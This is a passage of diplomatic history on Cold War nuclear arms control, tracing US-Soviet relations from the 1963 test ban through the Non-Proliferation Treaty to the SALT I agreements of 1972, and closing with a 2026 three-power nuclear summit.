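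The thaw lasted eighteen months from the signing of the test ban, if the bombing is what ended it. But Kohler thought the Soviet leaders had decided several months before his April 1965 report to play a larger part in Southeast Asia, even if that damaged relations with Washington. Khrushchev had kept his distance from the conflict. His successors were competing with China for the loyalty of militant communist parties, and they could not easily do that while ignoring Hanoi. The quarrel with Beijing, which had made a treaty with the West attractive to Khrushchev in 1963, now gave Moscow a reason to keep away from Washington. Kohler's account suggests that the change of leaders mattered more than the friendly invitations of early 1965 imply, although the bombing still made it much harder for the new leaders to meet Johnson.

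### The missile build-up after Cuba

Some Soviet officials concluded from the Cuban missile crisis that their country must never again be so much weaker than the United States. American diplomats later said that Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, warned the American negotiator John McCloy soon after the crisis that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. Their account is second-hand, but the Soviet arms build-up that followed is well documented.

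In October 1962 the Soviet Union had about 20 to 40 intercontinental missiles ready to fire, depending on the estimate, and the United States had about 170. The American force stopped growing at 1,054 in 1967, while the Soviet force passed 1,000 in 1969 and kept growing, although the United States still had far more missiles on submarines.

Moscow would probably have built many of these missiles without the crisis. It approved one of the two main types, the R-36, in April 1962, six months before the crisis, and the other, the UR-100, in March 1963. Khrushchev also already knew he was behind, which was partly why he sent missiles to Cuba. The humiliation probably strengthened the argument for building so many, and his removal brought in leaders who were less inclined to limit defence spending.

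Kennedy also thought that nuclear strength had decided the outcome in Cuba. According to Cameron, Kennedy told Adenauer in November 1962 that the United States had got its way "because it had superior conventional and nuclear forces", and that the West should strengthen both. McNamara later told Adenauer privately that greater Western military power had made the test ban possible. Both superpowers therefore had reasons to keep building up their forces after the crisis, although it had also made them more willing to negotiate.

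Johnson and McNamara hoped that Moscow would accept American superiority because a long arms race would strain the Soviet economy. *First Steps toward SALT, 1966–1969*, a chapter in a book by Cameron, argues that they were too optimistic because they assumed that Soviet leaders cared about living standards as much as Americans did. A freeze on missile numbers in the mid-1960s would have suited Washington but made permanent the inferiority that Moscow was trying to escape.

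### Whether the opening closed in 1965

The State Department's historical publications give different impressions of the Johnson years. The Office of the Historian introduced its volume on the Soviet Union by judging that Johnson's policy "ultimately failed to achieve much progress", mostly because of Vietnam. *Release of Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XI* (1997), which introduced the volume on arms control, emphasized successful negotiations and work that led to later agreements. In a 2006 article on the origins of détente, the historian Hal Brands also argues that quiet progress on arms control continued until 1968.

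The Outer Space Treaty is a good test of his argument because the two governments negotiated it during the freeze. They signed it on 27 January 1967, and it entered into force that October. It repeated the 1963 resolution's ban in almost the same words but made it legally binding. It also reserved the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes. American diplomats in Moscow called the freeze "controlled", meaning that Soviet leaders made exceptions when an agreement was overwhelmingly in their interest. Kohler thought they wanted this treaty because they could not afford an arms race in space.

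The treaty shows that Brands is right about continued progress, but it was an easy agreement to make. Washington had already said in 1963 that it saw no military use for weapons in orbit. The treaty did not provide for inspecting satellites or restrict missiles that pass through space on the way to their targets. In November 1967 McNamara disclosed that the Soviet Union was developing a weapon that would enter orbit but come down before completing a full circle. He did not consider the tests a violation because they involved no nuclear warheads.

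The joint Moon mission depended much more on the two leaders. In a report held by the National Security Archive, NASA advised Johnson that any large extension of cooperation would need his initiative and, it seemed, Khrushchev's personal support. Khrushchev's son Sergei said in a 1997 interview with SpaceCast, carried by TerraDaily, that his father had decided in 1963 that "maybe he should accept" Kennedy's offer. Little other evidence supports this recollection, and the Soviet missile forces firmly opposed the idea. Sergei Khrushchev also said that his father lost interest after Kennedy died, partly because he had no personal relationship with Johnson.

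By February 1964, Bundy was recommending only joint unmanned flights in support of a Moon landing (*Memorandum for the President*, 1964). At the end of April, NASA reported that Moscow had still not responded to the UN offer. On 3 August, more than two months before Khrushchev fell, the Soviet government made its own crewed landing a national priority. A change of leader could also end the cuts by mutual example, because they rested on private messages and no text obliged a successor to continue them.

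Brezhnev and Kosygin kept the test ban and completed the Consular Convention, both signed before they took power. In 1966 they also agreed to direct flights between the two countries, and talks on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons moved forward in the same period. They were slower to discuss their own arsenal. When Johnson pressed Kosygin for talks on missiles at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin wanted to deal with Vietnam and the Middle East first, and he did not agree to talks until June 1968.

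## France, China and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

France and China both rejected the test ban within a week of the envoys initialling it on 25 July 1963. France had exploded its first nuclear bomb in 1960 and China was preparing to test one, so both had more to lose from a ban on atmospheric tests than countries with no weapons programme. China's test in October 1964 gave the United States and the Soviet Union a new reason to agree on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but they took almost four more years to finish it.

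### De Gaulle's reasons and Beijing's

President Charles de Gaulle explained his refusal at a press conference on 29 July. According to Time's *Cold War*, he argued that the treaty neither removed the danger of nuclear war nor slowed the arms race, and so "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us". He suggested that the four nuclear powers hold a conference on dismantling the missiles and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons, but this had almost no chance of happening. His main objection was that France would lose its security and independence without its own nuclear force. He also resented the Americans and British for discussing a non-aggression pact with Moscow without the Europeans. According to Time's *France*, he joked on another occasion that most of the signatories could not test anyway, so the treaty was like asking someone not to swim the Channel.

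By October the French government had adopted a programme of tests in the Pacific. The French Foreign Ministry's *Dépêche circulaire à tous les postes diplomatiques sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (1963) prepared diplomats for a campaign against the tests.

China replied to the treaty on 31 July by demanding the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. As first steps, the Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* called on governments to close all foreign military bases, create nuclear-free zones, stop trading in nuclear weapons and the data needed to make them, and end all tests, including those underground. Two days later Premier Zhou Enlai proposed a world conference of heads of government. Neither superpower was likely to accept terms that would have broken up its alliances.

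According to a document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Beijing also complained on more practical grounds that the nuclear powers had set up a monopoly and wanted to "manacle" China, and that socialist countries could not depend on the weapons of one socialist state. China had reason to doubt that it could depend on Soviet weapons. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, describe how Moscow promised China a sample atomic bomb but ended its nuclear assistance without delivering one.

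De Gaulle had similar doubts about the United States. American officials understood that he wanted a French force for a crisis in which the United States chose not to use its nuclear weapons. A treaty that Washington and Moscow had negotiated privately could only strengthen such doubts in Paris and Beijing. France kept testing in the atmosphere until September 1974, and China until 16 October 1980, sixteen years after its first test.

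### Kennedy's offer to France

Kennedy tried to prevent the French refusal by offering nuclear help. France needed tests to learn how to improve its warheads, and the United States could supply much of that knowledge. Supporters of the offer added that Washington had already helped Britain, and that continued French testing might give Moscow an excuse to leave the treaty.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, disagreed. In *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22*, he argued that Khrushchev wanted the treaty too much to abandon it over a French test. American help for France would lead China to press Moscow harder for the same kind of help. It would also anger the West Germans, whom Washington expected to sign the test ban and remain without nuclear weapons while Americans worked with French scientists. Other allies would conclude that the best way to get something from Washington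 was to treat it badly. Ball expected Beijing to claim that white Western nations shared the bomb only with each other.

Kennedy made the offer anyway, but kept it vague. Charles Bohlen, his ambassador in Paris, warned that the "fuzziness" might cause trouble later, when the French discovered how limited the help would be. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* shows that the president and his advisers decided against making the wording more precise. In *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, delivered on 25 July, Kennedy asked de Gaulle to delay his decision and said Washington would explore alternatives that might make French tests in the three environments unnecessary.

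De Gaulle announced his refusal four days later. Kennedy publicly recognised France as a nuclear power at a press conference on 1 August, and hinted that he would help if France cooperated in NATO's nuclear defence (NZPA-Reuter, *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France*). This condition was the main difficulty. Ball advised in *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle* (1963) that de Gaulle would accept help only without political conditions. De Gaulle wanted nuclear weapons so that he could act independently, and Kennedy was asking him to give up that main benefit.

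The three signatories had already prepared for refusals. During the Moscow talks, the Soviets stated a reservation about France and the Americans one about China, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. Washington also told Harriman to ask the Russians not to comment if de Gaulle refused, and to warn them that if they did, the United States would have to say something similar about China. Each superpower could have cited the other's difficult ally as a reason to leave the treaty, but neither did. Kennedy had told Macmillan in June that the United States would have to resume testing once China tested, but when China tested in 1964, Johnson kept to the treaty.

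### The approach to Khrushchev about China

Kennedy worried much more about a Chinese bomb than a French one. In January 1963 he told the National Security Council that the main purpose of the test ban talks was to "halt or delay" the Chinese bomb. Harriman wrote to him the next day that the two superpowers could together "compel China to stop nuclear development", if necessary by threatening to destroy its facilities.

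Burr and Richelson trace what followed through declassified documents. In April the Joint Chiefs listed ways to put pressure on Beijing, including propaganda, a blockade, air strikes and a tactical nuclear strike on a Chinese target. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, thought overt force was unrealistic, partly because China might sign a test ban under threat and then break it. But he believed Soviet cooperation might decide whether China escalated or gave in. In May McGeorge Bundy suggested to Dobrynin that the two governments discuss the Chinese programme privately. Dobrynin would not discuss China and instead complained about NATO's planned nuclear fleet.

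Officials also considered disguising an attack. In June a White House meeting on the test ban touched on an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded this in his diary, but the State Department's published history left the passage out, according to the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014). William Foster later recalled Kennedy wondering aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane".

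On 15 July Kennedy told Harriman to warn Khrushchev that even a small Chinese nuclear force "could be very dangerous to us all". Harriman was to find out whether Khrushchev would limit or prevent China's nuclear development himself, or accept American action to do so. Khrushchev played down the danger and said that countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. He also refused to isolate Beijing as long as France stayed outside the test ban. Despite his quarrel with Beijing, Khrushchev could hardly have discussed action against another communist country with American envoys.

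Moscow preferred to put diplomatic pressure on China. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department*, Harriman reported that Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, wanted "all 130 countries" to join the test ban so that poorer nations, especially in Africa, would press China to join too. Harriman decided to say less about a wider agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons because he expected the Soviet side to respond by criticizing the NATO fleet.

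Historians disagree about how close Kennedy came to using force. Bundy later described the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", but Burr and Richelson show that there was planning. On 31 July 1963 a Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack the Chinese facilities with conventional weapons. They completed one in December, but it required so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack as well. In September Kennedy had discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, and asked whether 300 to 500 men could be flown to an installation as distant as Baotou without being shot down. Kennedy was clearly interested in stopping the programme, but the documents do not show that he decided to attack it.

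An attack might also have hit the wrong target. American analysts believed Baotou had a reactor making plutonium for China's first bomb. Baotou had no such reactor, and the bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts wrongly thought was too small to produce it.

### China's test of 16 October 1964

By the autumn of 1964 Washington expected a Chinese test soon. A memorandum of 15 September, held by the National Security Archive, shows that President Johnson's advisers had provisionally ruled out a pre-emptive strike. The president was running for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation, and Moscow was still not interested in joint action. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had questioned whether the danger was as great as Kennedy believed. He argued that a small Chinese force would not change the military balance in Asia, because the United States could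 destroy it and China could not strike back at American territory. He worried more about the political effect on China's neighbours.

China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) called the test ban "a big fraud" and promised that China would never use nuclear weapons first. It argued that the nuclear powers would be more willing to abolish their weapons once their opponents also had them. It also accused the United States of putting nuclear weapons into West German hands through the NATO fleet, a complaint the Soviet Union shared.

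Analysts had been forecasting China's nuclear test for years, and unlike the Cuban Missile Crisis, it did not force any leader to choose within hours between war and retreat. It was alarming because of what it implied about other countries. The CIA considered China to be "near the margin of bare subsistence", as Cameron notes, so many richer countries could presumably build a bomb if they wanted one. McNamara had named India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden, Israel, West Germany and China as countries that might build one in the near term.

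### The Gilpatric committee

Johnson asked the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation how to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, chaired it, and its members included Arthur Dean, who had taken part in the test ban negotiations, and Herbert York, who had defended the ban in the Senate. The committee reported on 21 January 1965 that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return".

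One option was to let friendly countries acquire nuclear weapons to balance China's. In September 1961 George McGhee, the State Department's head of policy planning, had proposed helping India to test a bomb before China did. Rusk refused because he thought it would lead the United States down "a jungle path from which I see no exit". The committee also rejected the option because it expected an Indian or Japanese bomb to prompt similar decisions in Pakistan, Israel and Egypt, and then probably in West Germany and other European countries.

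The members disagreed at first, but they unanimously recommended trying to stop any further spread of nuclear weapons. They wanted the United States to seek a worldwide non-proliferation treaty, a complete test ban and nuclear-free zones in Latin America and Africa. They were willing to go ahead with the test ban even if France and China stayed out. They also suggested using both offers and pressure with particular countries.

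| Country | Offers | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| India | A promise to act if another country attacked it with nuclear weapons; scientific aid; a larger role in the United Nations | A review of economic and military aid |
| Japan | A firmer American defence commitment; prestigious scientific projects | None listed |
| Israel | Continued assurances that Egypt would not overrun it | Withdrawal of those assurances |
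| Egypt | American efforts to restrain an Israeli bomb | A warning that those efforts would probably fail if Egypt built one |
| France | A place in a joint NATO nuclear force | No help with testing, and support for international measures against it |

The committee told the United States to restrain itself too, because it doubted that other countries would go without nuclear weapons indefinitely while the superpowers kept building more. It proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, with cuts of perhaps 30 per cent, and an 18-to-24-month halt in building new launchers for long-range missiles and missile defences. It also thought that Khrushchev's removal might provide an "immediate opportunity", since the new Soviet leaders would probably review their nuclear policy.

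Johnson kept the report secret. The Washington Post's *Johnson Gets Report on Nuclear Policies* (1965), published the day after the committee delivered the report, left unclear what the administration intended to do. The White House never formally issued the directive that the committee had drafted to carry out its advice. Arms Control Wonk's *The Gilpatric Committee Report* (2009) nominates the report as the most important American report on nuclear arms control to receive so little attention.

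### The multilateral force

The main obstacle to a treaty was the NATO fleet, officially called the multilateral force, an idea President Eisenhower had taken up in 1960. Its ships would carry nuclear missiles and have mixed crews from allied countries. A council of the participating governments would control the fleet, but the United States would keep a veto over firing the missiles. Supporters hoped that a share in the fleet would satisfy West Germany's wish for a say in nuclear decisions and make a German bomb less likely.

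Moscow still feared that the proposed NATO nuclear fleet would bring West Germany closer to having nuclear weapons, so the two governments could not agree on what a non-proliferation treaty should forbid. Washington wanted to ban only the transfer of independent control of nuclear weapons to another country, which would have allowed the fleet. Moscow wanted to ban shared control too. When Gromyko raised the issue in October 1963, Rusk answered that a government that had "slept with China" could not object to Americans "holding the hand of Miss Germany".

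The Gilpatric committee was divided on the fleet. Several members thought that it or something similar might be essential to stop West Germany from building its own bomb. Others believed that closer consultation would be enough, and that Washington could warn the Germans that American troops would leave if they built one. A third group wanted to emphasise German reunification, which a German bomb would make impossible. The members agreed that work on a treaty should not wait for the outcome.

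According to Cameron, the two governments settled the dispute in the second half of 1966, when each gave up part of its position. Johnson let the fleet plan lapse without publicly renouncing it, and West Germany received a permanent seat on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discussed nuclear policy. The Soviet Union accepted this group. It also stopped demanding that the treaty explicitly ban NATO's existing arrangements, under which allied forces trained to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime while the United States controlled the weapons. The negotiators kept the wording loose enough for each government to defend it at home.

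On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet delegations in Geneva submitted identical drafts of the treaty, with the article on inspections left blank. Inspections, amendments and security assurances for countries without nuclear weapons were among the main subjects of the following months, according to an official history held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025).

### What the treaty required

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 59 other countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries met this definition, including France and China, although neither of those two had agreed to the treaty. The five may not give nuclear weapons or control over them to anyone, or help other countries to make them. All other members promise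 not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, which check that they are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses.

In return, the treaty affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Diplomats often call this exchange the treaty's bargain. Cameron draws on two other scholars to show that both parts were weaker than they sound. Dane Swango found that the United States was wary of giving members extra nuclear help or of cutting off important non-members such as Brazil. Matthew Harries points out that the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament talks but not to conclude them. In Harries's view, many governments accepted this because they mainly wanted their neighbours not to get the bomb, and the promise made their own lower status easier to defend.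 The treaty also provided for a review conference, where these governments could keep pressing for disarmament.

India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa refused to sign the treaty, and West Germany did not ratify it until 1975. Of the six countries in the committee's predicted chain reaction, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty and acquired nuclear weapons, although Israel has never confirmed this. Japan, Egypt and West Germany joined and did not build them. This does not prove that the treaty stopped them, because governments that wanted the bomb had a good reason not to join. The committee had also warned that the spread might accelerate within months, but India did not test a nuclear device until 1974.

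### Whether China's test caused the treaty

The treaty's central idea predated the Chinese bomb. In December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement under which nuclear powers would not hand over control of their weapons and other countries would not make or acquire them. These became the main promises of the 1968 treaty. The Soviet Union responded positively to American proposals for such an agreement from August 1962, and Gromyko discussed one with Kennedy in October 1963, a year before China's first nuclear test. Gromyko acknowledged that it would make China's political position harder.

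Fear of a West German bomb explains Soviet interest in the treaty better than fear of China does. By October 1964 no treaty could stop China from acquiring the bomb, but one could still stop West Germany. Ball had noted in 1963 that a French bomb did not frighten Khrushchev, but that a German one might. But this fear was already old by 1966, so it does not explain that year's compromise.

The best argument that the Chinese test was a cause of the treaty concerns India. China and India had fought a border war in 1962, and the Gilpatric committee thought that the test had put particular pressure on India to build a bomb. In Cameron's account, Johnson remained cautious about giving up the fleet until China tested again and new evidence suggested that India was moving towards a weapon. Both superpowers compromised only after that. If Cameron is right, China's tests made Washington choose between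 two aims it already had, a fleet that would reassure West Germany and a treaty that might restrain India.

Even so, the compromise came about two years after the first Chinese test, when the fleet had few enthusiastic supporters in Europe outside West Germany. Washington would probably have abandoned the fleet eventually even without the Chinese bomb, and Washington and Moscow could then have returned to the terms of the Irish resolution. The test probably made the treaty more urgent and helped to bring it forward, but it is a less convincing explanation of why the two governments wanted a treaty at all.

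### Agreements that leave out other nuclear powers

France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, more than two decades after it entered into force. By then both had large nuclear forces, and joining did not require them to give up any weapons. Neither has signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union could negotiate that treaty quickly in 1963 because so few governments took part, but they then had little influence over the governments they had left out.

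As China's nuclear arsenal has grown, its absence from agreements limiting such arsenals has become a larger problem. New START has no successor, and President Donald Trump wants any new reductions to include China. Beijing has consistently rejected this because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Beijing made a similar objection in 1963, when it accused the leading nuclear powers of trying to make their advantage permanent.

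Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, in the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration contained no reductions and no timetable for negotiations (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). Putin acknowledged afterwards that it set no ambitious goals.

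The promise of a dialogue was still a change, because the existing contacts had largely broken down. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) explains that the United States ended its strategic stability talks with Russia after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. China and the United States last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. Before the summit, Xi repeated China's call to eventually abolish nuclear weapons but left out its usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate. Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, and that this was "a hard thing" for him to do.

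## The invasion of Czechoslovakia and the first limits on strategic arms

On 1 July 1968, the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, Johnson and Kosygin announced that their governments would discuss limits on long-range missiles and missile defences. Seven weeks later, on the night before Johnson was due to announce a summit, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The arms talks did not begin until November 1969. They ended in May 1972 with the first limits on strategic arms, the weapons each superpower could use to strike the other's homeland. That agreement did not closely follow a nuclear confrontation between the two, so it is a useful test of the idea that arms control depends on a crisis.

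### The night of 20 August

By mid-August the two governments had settled most of the arrangements. In *Text of letter from Chairman of the USSR Council of Minister*, Kosygin (1968) proposed that special delegations start work in Geneva on 30 September, and the Soviet leaders invited Johnson to Leningrad for early October. The White House planned to announce the summit at 10 a.m. on 21 August.

Dobrynin came to see Johnson at 8.15 the evening before. He read out a message that Soviet units were entering Czechoslovakia, where a reforming communist government had relaxed censorship. Moscow claimed that this government had asked for help and said the events "should not harm" relations with the United States. According to the State Department's *Summary of Meeting* (1968), Johnson, who was hard of hearing, promised to study the text in the morning and went back to discussing the announcement.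 At about the same time, Rusk was telling a Democratic Party committee that he expected early and important arms talks with Moscow, as the CIA's *From Washington Post, Friday, 23 Aug 1968* (1968) records.

Two hours later Johnson asked the National Security Council whether the United States could still talk to Moscow without seeming to condone the invasion. According to the meeting notes, published with the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Czechoslovakia to the Department of State* (1968), General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, advised that the United States did not have the forces to intervene. Johnson sent Rusk to see Dobrynin that night and dropped the announcement.

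The invasion began less than a day before Johnson was due to announce the summit, but an earlier announcement would probably not have saved it. He would still have had to decide whether to visit Leningrad while Soviet troops occupied Prague. Clark Clifford, the defence secretary, had warned in July that Moscow might intervene and advised Johnson not to rush. The Soviet leaders seem to have thought they could invade and negotiate at the same time, since they approved Kosygin's letter only two or three days before the troops moved.

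Johnson tried to revive the summit in September, and Moscow responded positively. Bohlen, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*, warned Rusk that Europeans would see a meeting as condoning the invasion. After Richard Nixon won the November election, Washington suggested meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 December, but Nixon had let Moscow know he "seriously objected", according to the Office of the Historian. Clifford correctly predicted that a new administration might need a year to prepare. The talks opened more than thirteen months after the date Kosygin had proposed. The invasion accounts for the first few months of that delay, and the change of president accounts for much of the rest.

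### Missile defence and multiple warheads

The delay mattered because American engineers were starting to flight-test missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. These warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs.

A hypothetical example shows the danger of putting several warheads on each missile. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, each missile carries one warhead, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. A side that fires all its missiles first destroys 500 of the other side's and leaves it with 500, but has none left itself. Now suppose each missile carries three warheads. The attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 2,000 warheads, which takes only 667 missiles. It keeps 333 missiles with 999 warheads, and the other side has no silo-based missiles left. In a crisis, both governments would have a reason to fire first.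 Real forces also included submarines and bombers, which would have survived to retaliate, so the temptation was weaker than in this example.

Missile defences could also favour the side that fired first. If 100 interceptors each stop one warhead, they barely weaken an attack by 1,000 single-warhead missiles. But if a first strike leaves the other side with only 100 such missiles, the same interceptors could stop its entire retaliation. MIRVs were a cheap way to defeat these defences, because 34 missiles with three warheads each carry enough warheads to use up all 100 interceptors.

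The Pentagon's main argument for MIRVs was that they guaranteed American missiles could get through Soviet defences. The Soviet Union had 67 interceptors around Moscow in 1969, according to Time's *SALT*, and might build more. John Foster, who had opposed the test ban in 1963 and now ran Pentagon research, told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that this guarantee made MIRVs stabilising and that their warheads were too small to threaten Soviet silos. Critics answered that American missiles could already overwhelm the Moscow system. They also pointed to defence officials' statements that they wanted to make the new submarine missile, Poseidon, accurate enough to hit "hard targets". The subcommittee's report, *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), includes both sides.

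### What happened during the delay

Governments could verify a ban on MIRVs only if they agreed on it early. Each side could monitor the other's test flights from a distance, but satellites could not show how many warheads a missile in a silo carried. Once one country had tested MIRVs enough to rely on them, the other would have to assume that its rival was deploying them.

*MIRV Testing*, an undated memorandum by an assistant secretary of defence, apparently from the summer of 1968, urged Clifford to postpone full flight tests until the end of the year. The postponement would have cost the Air Force $5 million to $10 million, but it would have left a ban possible without delaying the missiles' entry into service. The first Minuteman III, a land-based missile designed for MIRVs, flew from Florida on 16 August, four days before the invasion. The proposal would have allowed partial tests, so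 the launch does not show whether Clifford rejected the advice.

Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, reports that Johnson's negotiating position did not mention MIRVs, partly to avoid a fight with the Joint Chiefs, but that the delegation was to send Washington any Soviet proposal for a halt. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the preparations at the State Department, believes that Johnson and Rusk would have proposed banning both MIRVs and missile defences if the talks had begun that autumn. They might not have succeeded, because Clifford opposed a MIRV ban, the Joint Chiefs insisted on inspections that Moscow was almost certain to refuse, and Johnson had only a few months left in office.

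By 1969, successful American flight tests had become an argument against a ban on such tests. Wheeler objected in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* that Soviet observers had watched the tests and would be suspicious of a proposal to stop them at that point. He also recalled how Moscow had ended the nuclear testing moratorium in 1961. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted a ban and warned Nixon that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". A committee under John McCloy also advised that satellites and other sensors could monitor a flight-test ban without inspectors, according to Arms Control Wonk (2016).

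Nixon continued the tests, and the first Minuteman III missiles entered service in 1970. Kissinger later explained in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that MIRVs were the only funded programme Washington could use to counter the Soviet build-up, and that he and his colleagues had doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones. In December 1974 he told reporters that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" in 1969 and 1970 (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009)).

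He regretted decisions that the Nixon administration made after the delay. In October 1969, the House subcommittee still saw no firm evidence that either country had passed the "point of no return". The invasion therefore made a MIRV ban harder to reach, but Nixon still had a chance to pursue one and mostly chose not to.

### Why the two governments agreed in 1972

The most important change was the growth of the Soviet missile force. In 1964 Moscow had rejected an American proposal for a freeze. During the talks its force of land-based intercontinental missiles grew from about 1,000 to about 1,500, while the American force stayed the same size. The United States still had more bombers and warheads, but the two sides were now roughly equal, and Soviet leaders could accept a freeze without accepting inferiority. Nixon had reason to want a freeze because the Soviet Union was adding about 200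 land-based missiles a year, according to the State Department history reprinted in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

Nixon could use missile defence as a bargaining chip. His Safeguard system was supposed to have twelve sites, but in August 1969 its funding passed the Senate by a single vote. Cameron describes this as part of a wider revolt against military spending that the Vietnam War had provoked. Moscow wanted to stop Safeguard because it feared American technology. Nixon was unlikely to get all twelve sites in any case, and *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from that May, acknowledged that Congress would not fund the full system. Both governments could therefore give up something they were unlikely to achieve in exchange for something they wanted.

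Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, so Soviet leaders did not have to admit inspectors, the issue that had blocked a complete test ban in 1963. Counting only launchers also made it easier to leave multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) out of the agreement.

China also affected Soviet calculations. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao (Damansky in Russian), an island in the Ussuri River. They clashed again on the Xinjiang border in August. That month a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Soviet forces attacked China's nuclear installations. In 1963 Kennedy had told Harriman to raise much the same possibility with Khrushchev. In September 1969 Kosygin met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport to calm the dispute, and in October Moscow agreed to open the missile talks with Washington.

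The border fighting gave Moscow a strong reason to avoid trouble with the West, but it cannot explain why Kosygin agreed to arms talks in June 1968, nine months before the first clash. The American opening to China came in July 1971, when Kissinger secretly visited Beijing and Nixon announced, on 15 July, that he would go there himself. Moscow had been slow to arrange a summit with Nixon but now moved faster, and in October Moscow and Washington announced a meeting for May 1972. Kissinger and Dobrynin had already reached the compromise on which the agreements rested, on 20 May 1971. In Cameron's account, Nixon had pushed for that compromise partly because his approaches to Beijing and his efforts to end the Vietnam War had achieved so little. China probably did more to bring about the summit than to shape the terms of the agreements.

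On 8 May 1972, two weeks before the summit, Nixon announced that American forces were mining North Vietnam's ports, which Soviet ships used. The bombing of North Vietnam in 1965 had ended Soviet interest in receiving Johnson, but this time Moscow wanted an agreement strongly enough that Brezhnev went ahead with the meeting.

### The terms of SALT I

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defences (The World and Japan Database, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1972). It allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a group of missile silos, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. The negotiators agreed that the two sites would be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, so that they could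 not form the core of a national system. The treaty also banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based defences. It had no expiry date, but either country could withdraw with six months' notice.

The Interim Agreement was a five-year freeze on launchers, meant to hold while the two sides negotiated a more complete agreement. It banned new silos after 1 July 1972 but did not specify how many each country had. The Soviet figure for land-based launchers in the table is an American estimate that includes silos still under construction, as reported in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021).

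| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers without replacing older ones | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum submarine launchers, if older launchers are dismantled | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

A country that wanted more submarine missiles had to give up an equal number of older ones. The totals therefore stayed at 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, an inequality that critics in the Senate attacked. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, defended it in a letter to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, arguing that with MIRVs the American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. The agreement did not limit bombers, mobile land-based missiles or the number of warheads on a missile.

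In both agreements, the two governments promised to verify compliance by national technical means and not to interfere with each other's satellites and sensors or deliberately hide weapons from them. They also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could raise suspected violations in private.

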